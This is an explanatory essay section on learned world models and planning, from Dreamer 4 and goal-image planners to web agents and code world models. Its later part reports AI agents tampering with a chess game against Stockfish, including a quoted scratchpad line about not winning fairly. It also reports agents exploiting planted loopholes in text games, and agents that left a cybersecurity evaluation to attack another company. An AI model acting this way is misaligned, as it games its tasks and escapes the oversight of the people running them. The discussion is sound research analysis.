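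Training had three phases. The world model first learned to predict the recorded video. Next, the program learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. It then practised those tasks inside the world model, as DreamerV3 does, but with a penalty for moving too far from the imitated behaviour, which kept practice closer to actions the recordings cover.

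Two design choices guard against a world model that predicts what people want to happen. Half of the training data showed players completing one of the tasks, and the other half was an ordinary sample of play. In the second phase, the world model learned only from the ordinary sample, because a model trained mostly on successes might predict success whatever the player does. Hafner and colleagues also withheld the agent's current task from the world model. Otherwise, it might learn that wood appears because the task is to collect it, rather than because the agent chops a tree.

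Dreamer 4 was tested in 1,000 games of 60 minutes, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games after further training to imitate the Minecraft players. Practice inside its learned model helped Dreamer 4 more with the harder items.

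During the tests, Dreamer 4 received a fixed sequence of prompts that told it which task to attempt next, so it did not plan the route to the diamond by itself. A person who knew the game had already worked out that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron, which requires a stone pickaxe. Dreamer 4 carried out each task from the screen, in a world it had not seen, using only a mouse and keyboard. This is difficult, but it is a different ability from working out which tasks are needed and in what order.

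### How much of Minecraft the model learned

Hafner and colleagues also let a person play inside the world model, which tested it on actions that the trained policy did not choose. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, including building a wall, riding a boat and fighting monsters. In the best rival model, the player completed five. When the player began to build a wall, that model often added large structures that nobody had built.

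The Dreamer 4 model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so it could not make a plan that depends on what the player left in a chest ten minutes ago. Items in the inventory also sometimes changed for no reason.

Another test bears more directly on whether a model can carry knowledge from one domain into another. Minecraft's Nether and End regions look very different from its ordinary Overworld and contain different blocks. The researchers trained a model on video from all three regions but supplied the players' actions only for the Overworld. They measured how accurately it predicted the effects of actions in the other two. On a scale where 0% is the accuracy of a model trained without actions and 100% is that of a model trained with all of them, it scored 76% on one measure of image accuracy and 80% on another.

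So the model could apply what it had learned about the controls in one region to places it knew only from watching. This is better evidence for a general world model than any of MuZero's scores. The model still needed video of the new regions, since one trained without video of the Nether made poor predictions there. The controls also do the same things in every region, whereas a plan that led from winning a chess prize to shopping at a supermarket would have to connect quite different kinds of action.

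Minecraft is a closed environment in the sense used here, although it is often called an open-world game because players can go where they like and choose their own aims. Its physics never change, the controls affect only the game, and the game starts again after a death. Nothing a player builds in the game can reach the computer that runs it or the code that counts the items. The game is still open in ways that chess is not, with hidden areas, unexpected monsters and a practically endless variety of landscapes.

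### Planning towards a picture

Robots act in the physical world, and some robot planners also change the sixth supplied condition, the reward. V-JEPA 2, published by Meta in 2025, plans towards an image of the desired result. It learns from video, then adapts to robots using a small amount of robot video. This is closer to a test of open-ended planning than the Veo experiment, because the planner chooses the movements itself.

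V-JEPA 2 belongs to a family called joint-embedding predictive architectures. These models turn an image into a latent state and predict later latent states without reconstructing the pixels. To plan, the program encodes the current camera image as z and the goal image as z_g. It then uses the model to predict the final latent state ẑ for a candidate sequence of actions, and it prefers sequences with a low cost,

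J = ‖ẑ − z_g‖².

This is the squared distance between the predicted result and the goal, z_g. If a cup is on the left and the goal image shows it on the right, a sequence of actions that moves the cup to the right should end closer to z_g.

The user can change the goal by supplying a different picture, without retraining the model. MuZero cannot do this because its model is trained for a single reward. In the earlier lamp example, a user could give the planner a photograph of the lit room. The model would still have to represent the lamp, and a model that does not reconstruct images could leave it out. But it would not be trained to ignore the lamp as irrelevant to a single reward.

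A picture is a limited way to state a goal. A photograph of a bottle of milk on a table doesn't show whether the milk should be bought, borrowed or stolen, or what should happen outside the frame. These limits matter little when a robot arm moves a block, but they would matter a great deal for a planner whose actions had wider effects.

### When the nearest goal is the wrong one

Several papers from 2026 examine this kind of planning in simulators, where researchers can repeat each test many times. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) shows that planning can go wrong even with a perfect model if the distance to the goal is a bad guide.

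Accuracy alone does not show whether distances in the latent space are useful for planning. The proof changes the scale of the latent state. Suppose the current state is at (0, 0), goal A is at (1, 0) and goal B is at (0, 2). Goal A is closer. Now multiply the first coordinate by 10 in both the encoding and the predictions. The model is exactly as accurate as before, but goal A is now at (10, 0), so goal B is closer.

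The problem appears in TwoRoom, a task where an agent must go through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room. A position just across the wall from the goal looks close but requires a long detour. Sommer and Schilling trained a critic on recorded movements to estimate how many steps remain, and used this estimate in place of the latent distance. The table shows success rates with LeWorldModel, one of the two models they tested. The standard planner uses repeated sampling, as in the earlier experiments with 300 sequences and 30 rounds.

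| Planner and measure of progress | Sequences run through the model per decision | 25-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard planner, latent distance | 9,000 | 84.0% | 13.3% |
| Standard planner, learned critic | 9,000 | 100.0% | 73.0% |
| RP1, learned critic | 9 | 100.0% | 99.3% |

With latent distance, the planner did well on the 25-step task but failed most of the time on the 100-step task. All these planners look only 25 actions ahead, so on the longer task they depend on a good estimate of how much remains. The critic provided that estimate when used with LeWorldModel. With the other model, PLDM, the critic did not help the standard planner on the longer task, where success fell from 52.0% to 49.3%.

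### Learning how to search

RP1, the program in the last row, learns how to improve a plan. It starts with a plan to do nothing and runs it through the model. The critic then estimates how far the predicted result is from the goal, and RP1 computes how small changes to each action would alter that estimate. A neural network uses this information to propose a change to the whole plan. After a few revisions, RP1 carries out the plan.

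Sommer and Schilling trained this network by rewarding revisions that brought the predicted result closer to the goal. The network never receives the goal or the situation as direct input, so it has to learn a general way of revising plans instead of a stored response to each case. On the 100-step task with PLDM, RP1 reached 94.0%, compared with 49.3% for the standard planner with the same critic. One possible reason is that the network learns when the suggested improvements are unreliable, whereas the standard planner chooses whichever plan scores best.

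RP1 learns how to plan, which is an advance on MuZero, whose search rule is fixed. A program that does this might adapt its search to problems its designers did not foresee. So far, though, RP1 needs retraining for every combination of model and environment. Like the cautious planners in the last section, it also limits the size of its actions to the range found in the recordings.

### How much search is enough

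More search is often unnecessary even with a fixed planner. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared full and reduced searches from the same starting positions. They accepted a smaller search once they were confident enough that it lowered the success rate by no more than a set amount. The table gives their results for LeWM, which is the sampling planner with LeWorldModel, and INTACT, which adds a network that proposes promising actions.

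| Task | LeWM: search needed | LeWM: success, full → reduced | INTACT: search needed | INTACT: success, full → reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 50.0% | 85% → 88% | 26.7% | 95% → 94% |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 13.3% | 71% → 74% | 3.3% | 98% → 100% |
| Reacher (moving a two-part arm) | 80.0% | 82% → 82% | 3.3% | 85% → 100% |
| TwoRoom | 30.0% | 91% → 91% | 3.3% | 100% → 100% |

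The search needed ranges from 3.3% of the full amount, which is one round of sampling instead of 30, to 80%. INTACT needs less search than LeWM on every task, which agrees with the evidence from MuZero that a good first guess replaces much of the search. On Reacher, INTACT did better with less search. Perhaps the longer search found plans that looked good only because of errors in the model, although the success rates alone cannot confirm this.

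In Push-T, the full and reduced searches often chose different actions but succeeded equally often. Many routes lead to the target, so a planner does not have to find the best one. This is encouraging for planning in the physical world, where finding the best plan is usually impossible. But these tasks are short and forgiving, and the only way to learn how much search is enough is to attempt the same situation repeatedly, which nobody can do before a decision that comes only once.

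### The supplied conditions outside board games

The table compares the video encoder, the two Minecraft programs and the simulated planners that work towards a goal image.

| Condition | MuZero-RC | DreamerV3 in Minecraft | Dreamer 4 in Minecraft | Goal-image planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transition rules | Learned | Learned from its own play | Learned from recordings | Learned from recordings |
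| 2. Legal actions within the search | Any setting from 0 to 255; no search in tests | No search | No search | Any movement within set limits |
| 3. Endings | The last frame | Predicted by the model; 30-minute limit | 60-minute limit | Short tasks with a fixed planning horizon |
| 4. The set of actions | One setting per frame | Game controls | Mouse and keyboard | Movements of an arm or agent |
| 5. Observations | Measurements of the whole video | The game's images | The screen | Camera images |
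| 6. Reward | Win or loss against past attempts | Points for 12 items | Labels for 20 tasks, and their order | A goal image |
| 7. Resets and practice | 400 million frames | 100 million steps | 2,541 hours of human play | Recorded movements and repeatable tests |

Only the goal-image planners let a user choose a new outcome after training without defining a score for it. MuZero's successors made no progress on this, so it is a real step towards planning about the world. The choice of outcomes is still narrow, because Sommer and Schilling trained a separate model for each environment. The model that guides an arm to a cube does not represent the doorway in TwoRoom, and the user's goal image must show something the model can already represent.

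## Language-model agents as evidence about planning in the open world

MuZero and its successors plan explicitly, but each learns a model of only the environment it trained on. A language-model agent starts with much broader knowledge, because its language model learned from a very wide range of human writing. The model is connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The agent reads a page or the output of its last command, writes its next action, and repeats this until the task ends. It has some knowledge of chess, prize money and supermarkets, and with a browser it can take actions related to all three. But most of these agents have no separate dynamics model and build no search tree. When one of them behaves as if it had foreseen a result, there is no forecast to inspect like those MuZero produces.

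Some researchers have added an explicit planner to a language model, which makes it possible to measure what planning contributes.

### Forecasting the result of a click

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, an agent that predicts the results of possible actions on a website before taking one. At each step, a language model proposes several actions and drops those that look irrelevant. For each remaining action, a language model writes a short description of how the page would change. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rates the predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages several ratings for each action and carries out the one with the highest average.

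This is consequentialist planning, as in MuZero's search. The goal is a sentence in English, so a user can change it without retraining anything or needing a picture of the result.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. VisualWebArena has 233 tasks on copies of three websites that researchers host themselves. The other two sets have 100 and 104 tasks on real websites.

| How the agent chooses | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
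|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, without forecasts | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer, forecasts by GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, forecasts by Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| WebDreamer, forecasts by Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| Tree search on the website itself | 26.2% | Not possible | Not possible |

With GPT-4o, planning added about 14, 11 and 5 completed tasks on the three sets. Planning helped on all three, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the samples are small and the automatic judge for Online-Mind2Web matches human judgments only 85% of the time. The quality of the forecasts also matters. With Qwen2-VL-7B, a small general model, planning did slightly worse than no planning on two of the three sets. Dreamer-7B, the same model further trained on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, nearly matched GPT-4o.

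To test whether the gain came only from comparing several actions, Gu and colleagues removed the forecasts and had the model rate the actions themselves. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, this version did only slightly better than acting directly and much worse than the full program.

WebDreamer did best when it imagined a single step, and imagining two or three steps gave smaller gains. In the longer simulations, the model tended to propose whatever action would complete the task, even if the imagined page did not offer it, so all the options looked about equally good. WebDreamer has nothing like MuZero's learned policy prior, which keeps the search away from impossible actions, so the second supplied condition, a list of legal actions within the search, is still a problem for it.

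Tree search on the website itself scored higher where it was possible, but it has to take real actions and then return to an earlier page. Gu and colleagues could do this on the hosted copies by resetting the site and repeating the earlier steps, but nobody can reset an order that has gone through on a real site. Searching the website was also slow, averaging 786 seconds per shopping task, compared with 179 for WebDreamer and 88 for acting directly. A model that can simulate actions is useful here for the same reason as in MuZero, and even more so because mistakes on the web are harder to undo than mistakes in Go.

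### Rules written as a program

A language model can also write the simulator that a game program needs. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in plain English and the records of five matches. The model wrote a Python program with functions for the legal moves, the next position, the end of the game and the score. Whenever the program's output differed from the records, the researchers showed the model the error and asked for a correction. Monte Carlo tree search then used the finished program, running 1,000 simulations per move.

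This agent played 100 matches in each seat against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. Lehrach and colleagues report that the agent matched or beat the direct player in nine of ten games, including some they had invented so that the model could not have read about them. In the five games without hidden information, however, many of the wins were forfeits. Players forfeited if they failed to give a valid move in time, and they could not see a list of legal moves.

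| Game | Wins moving first (forfeits) | Wins moving second (forfeits) |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Generalised chess | 100 (92) | 100 (97) |
| Connect Four | 100 (2) | 100 (1) |
| Generalised noughts and crosses | 89 (0) | 93 (0) |
| Noughts and crosses | 5 (0) | 0 (0) |

The backgammon result shows only that the program could work out which moves were legal and the direct player could not. Connect Four and the generalised version of noughts and crosses are much better evidence for lookahead, because the direct player made valid moves and still lost. Ordinary noughts and crosses left little to gain, since nearly all games were draws. Planning clearly did worse in only one game, an invented card game called Hand of War, where it won about a third of the time and lost about 60%.

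Search using the written program also played against the same search using the true rules. The results were roughly even in most games, but in backgammon the program won only 8 games moving first and 7 moving second, even though it reproduced 99.9% of the test transitions. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two players as similarly good in every game of this group, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The cause is unclear.

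One possible cause of such a gap is a small error in a rule that often decides games. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) first reproduced the advantage of written programs, which beat the same model playing Connect Four directly by 29 wins to 1. He then left a tie-break rule out of the description of a small board game. The rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. The resulting program passed every test on random games and was right about more than 98% of the positions its own search visited. However, it scored 0.404 against a player with the true rules, compared with 0.495 for an even match.

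The expected harm from a missing rule is

harm = c · (1 − q)ᴺ,

where c is the cost in play, q is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and N is the number of random games used for testing. Here c is 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091 and q is 0.025. With 20 test games, there is a 60% chance that none triggers the rule, so the expected harm is about 0.055. With 200, that chance falls below 1%. But if random play triggered the rule only once in 10,000 games, 200 tests would miss it 98% of the time.

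The language models Aguilar Martín tested did not infer the missing rule or repair the program, even when he supplied examples of the rule at work. They translated only the rules they had been given. The tests covered small games and one family of models, so better models may do better. Still, code world models meet the first supplied condition in an older way than MuZero does, because a person has to write the rules in English before a language model can turn them into code. Nobody can write a complete description of the open world, and the rare events left out could be the ones that matter most.

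### Running a simulated business

A better oven in a pizza shop costs a known amount and shortens preparation by a known time. It could also please customers, attract more of them and raise sales, but these effects are uncertain. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) models the two kinds of business effect separately. A language model writes code for the certain effects. For the uncertain ones, it proposes a diagram of which quantities influence which others, and a search revises the diagram to fit recorded data. Small neural networks then learn the probabilities. A search program uses the finished model to plan, without the language model.

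In a simulated coffee shop, the revised diagram included a link from customer satisfaction to the number of customers on the same day, which the written description did not state. After 50 days, the planner had an average budget of 9,951. With a model that predicted each uncertain quantity separately, the average was 4,853 and the shop sometimes went bankrupt. The two models predicted the next day about equally well on average, but they differed in whether the predicted quantities were consistent with each other. An average prediction score therefore again failed to show which model was better for planning.

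In the second test, the agent ran a theme park, building rides, setting prices and hiring staff. The table shows how often the park avoided bankruptcy.

| Model used by the tree search | After 10 days | After 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| CASSANDRA | 95% | 95% |
| Each uncertain quantity on its own | 90% | 29% |
| Quantities linked in a random order | 54% | 47% |
| WALL-E, which predicts with a language model | 66% | 27% |

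The models in the first two rows both supported good decisions for ten days, but only one did for fifty. The comparison with WALL-E is less fair because its predictions were so slow and expensive that its search ran only 2 iterations per decision, compared with 90 for CASSANDRA.

Every agent in these tests used some model to compare plans, so the results do not show what planning adds over acting directly. The theme-park results also depended on data from a planner with access to the true simulator. The search looked three actions ahead and used hand-written advice, such as a preferred ratio of drink, food and speciality shops. CASSANDRA still comes closest of these systems to tracing effects from one kind of thing to another, from hiring a cleaner to a tidier park to higher income. All of those effects stay within the simulated business and feed into a single number, the budget.

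### Chess with access to the computer

Agents without a separate planner have behaved more surprisingly. In early 2025, Palisade Research asked seven language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them or any human. Fortune (2025) reported that the models played Black and entered their moves through a command line. They also had a scratchpad for writing out their reasoning. Some of the models tampered with the game instead of playing it.

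TIME reported that the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. Both are reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through problems at length. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers hinted at the possibility. OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini did not try.

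The rates are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that developers change their models without announcing it, so the same test might give different results later. Preliminary tests found higher rates for o1-preview, but the researchers left those results out after the rates dropped. Heavy demand on DeepSeek's service reduced R1's reasoning time, which may have lowered its success rate.

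In the earlier terms, Stockfish was playing logical chess, while o1-preview was playing real-world chess. MuZero could not have played real-world chess, however good its model. The table shows why and includes one later chess experiment for comparison.

| Player | Source of the rules | What its actions can affect | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Programmers | The board | The board |
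| MuZero | Its own games | The board | The board |
| Agents in *Agent Plasticity* | Text, feedback and saved notes | The board, through a restricted interface, and its own tools | The board and its own files |
| Models in Palisade's study | Text | The board and the computer running the game | The board and the game's files |

AlphaZero and MuZero differ in the first column, and neither can tamper with anything. Palisade's models differ from both in the last two columns, the set of actions and the observations (conditions 4 and 5). A player given perfect rules by a programmer could also tamper with the game if it had the same access and knew how to use it.

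The third row comes from *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), in which newer agents could improve at chess by saving Python programs, strategies and notes between games. The agents could not reach the opponent's program, which ruled out the kind of tampering Palisade reported. Claude Fable 5 raised its score against a restricted Stockfish from 37.5% to about 73%, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from almost zero to 37%, with no change to either network. Because the agents could write and run their own programs, these scores do not show how much of the lookahead takes place in the language model.

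The improvement also depended on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol improved most efficiently in the board games, but in NetHack, a long dungeon game with much hidden information, its average score fell from about 570 to 420.

### Planted loopholes

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on a larger scale in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They put loopholes into 21 text games, including Wordle, Battleship and sliding puzzles. Besides making moves, each agent could use commands to look through a simulated set of files, which might contain the solution, a bug in the game's code or the opponent's instructions. The environment automatically recorded when an agent used a loophole.

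Across 12 models, agents used a loophole in an average of 17% of trials, each made up of three games in a row. The rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Exploiting a bug was the most common kind of loophole use, at 35%, and altering the opponent's instructions was the least common, at 4%. For most of the five models that Roth and colleagues studied more closely, the rate rose as the game became harder. Forbidding loophole use reduced it but did not eliminate it. In repeated games of Wordle, agents often took several games to find the loophole and then nearly always used it again.

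Some of this may be exploration, since opening the file with the solution counts as using a loophole even if the agent did not know what the file contained. The designers also planted every loophole and supplied the commands needed to reach it, so the test measures whether an agent will use a loophole, not whether it can find one that nobody thought of.

In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported on OpenAI agents that had left their cybersecurity evaluation in July and attacked another company's systems.

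### Forecast or habit

The agents may have a model of the world in their networks and choose actions because they expect them to work. They may instead be repeating patterns that worked in training or that people have often described. In that case they would be pseudoconsequentialist in Arbital's sense, like a rat in a maze that repeats the turns that once led to food.

The scratchpads are the most direct evidence for planning. In a losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then tampered with the game. This reads like means-end reasoning, but the model could have reproduced both the reasoning and the act from the many stories people have written about players who cheat when they are losing. A written forecast may not determine the action that follows it. WebDreamer's forecasts do determine its actions, because the program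 compares their scores and must take the action with the best one.

The rates do not fit simple planning to win. About one in six of o1-preview's attempts to cheat succeeded, while honest play against Stockfish had almost no chance. A planner that aimed only to win and had accurate estimates of these odds would have tried to cheat in nearly every game. In most games, o1-preview either did not consider cheating, misjudged its chances, or had learned some reason not to cheat. Roth and colleagues' finding about difficulty is also ambiguous. A planner would turn to a loophole more often as its chance of winning honestly fell, but so would an agent that had learned to look for shortcuts whenever it got stuck.

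Ordinary chess gives some support to the second reading. In *Game Arena* (2026), language models played each other without outside help. They all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, and the weaker models' positions got steadily worse as the games went on. Players that know common openings would do this if they had less knowledge to draw on as the positions became unfamiliar. It could also mean that the models look ahead, but badly. The ratings ranged from 1,325 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 122 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the explanation may differ between models.

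Byrnes's view, that the steps in a language model's plan come almost entirely from human writing, belongs with the second reading. Arbital questions whether that view is reassuring, because people plan, and a system that imitates their planning closely enough must represent it internally. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also suggests that agents competent at enough different goals contain a model of their environment, although it does not show that they use the model to plan. Both readings can therefore be true of a single agent, which might follow habit at most steps and forecast at a few.

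### Evidence that would separate the readings

The best test is to change what an action leads to and nothing else. Suppose a game's manual describes two files, one that sets the real position and one that sets only the picture on the screen. Researchers swap the two roles at random between trials and change only the relevant line of the manual. From the first trial, an agent that forecasts the effect of its action would alter whichever file sets the real position, while an agent acting from habit would favour the same file each time or choose at random.

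Telling the agent that cheating now loses the game would be less informative. An agent that then stopped cheating might have foreseen the loss, or might only have responded to the disapproval in the instruction, as many did when Roth and colleagues forbade loopholes. The files avoid this problem because neither version of the manual contains a judgment about cheating.

Researchers could also change the forecast. This is easy in WebDreamer, where forecasts are text. Replacing a description of a good result with a description of a bad one should change the action. In an agent without a separate planner, researchers would first have to find where the network represents the expected result. They could then alter only that and see whether the action changed to match. A matching change would be strong evidence of planning. If the action didn't change to match, the evidence against planning would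 be weaker, because they might have altered the wrong representation.

Testing on unfamiliar material helps to rule out recall. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses engine evaluations to distinguish valid reasoning from failed recall. To test planning in the open world, the connection between domains would have to be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might have to notice that a delay in one invented system changes a price in another, and use this to reach a goal in a third, when no text describes the combination. If it did so reliably without trial and error, learned patterns would be a poor explanation for its success.

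### What this leaves open about MuZero-style systems

Even clear proof that language models plan would be weak evidence about a planner that learns its model from its own experience. Before its first game against Stockfish, o1-preview had already learned a great deal from text about files, commands and chess programs, whereas MuZero with the same command line would start with none of this knowledge. A keyboard has about 95 characters, so random typing would produce a particular 30-character command roughly once in 10⁵⁹ attempts. Until it did, nothing in MuZero's training would favour that command.

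If a single button issued the same command, MuZero could discover it by accident, as in the earlier example of the card and the camera. Tampering requires access to the computer, but how likely a planner is to discover how to tamper also depends on how it explores and what it already knows. Palisade's study did not vary access, exploration and prior knowledge separately.

WebDreamer and the code world models combine a language model with search. Their broad knowledge comes from human text, and the search works only with what the language model has predicted or written down. These systems therefore show that a planner can use such knowledge, but not that it could acquire it by acting, as MuZero learned Go. MuZero's failures with unfamiliar plans are also weak evidence about language-model agents, which can get an unfamiliar action right the first time because somebody else has already described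 it.
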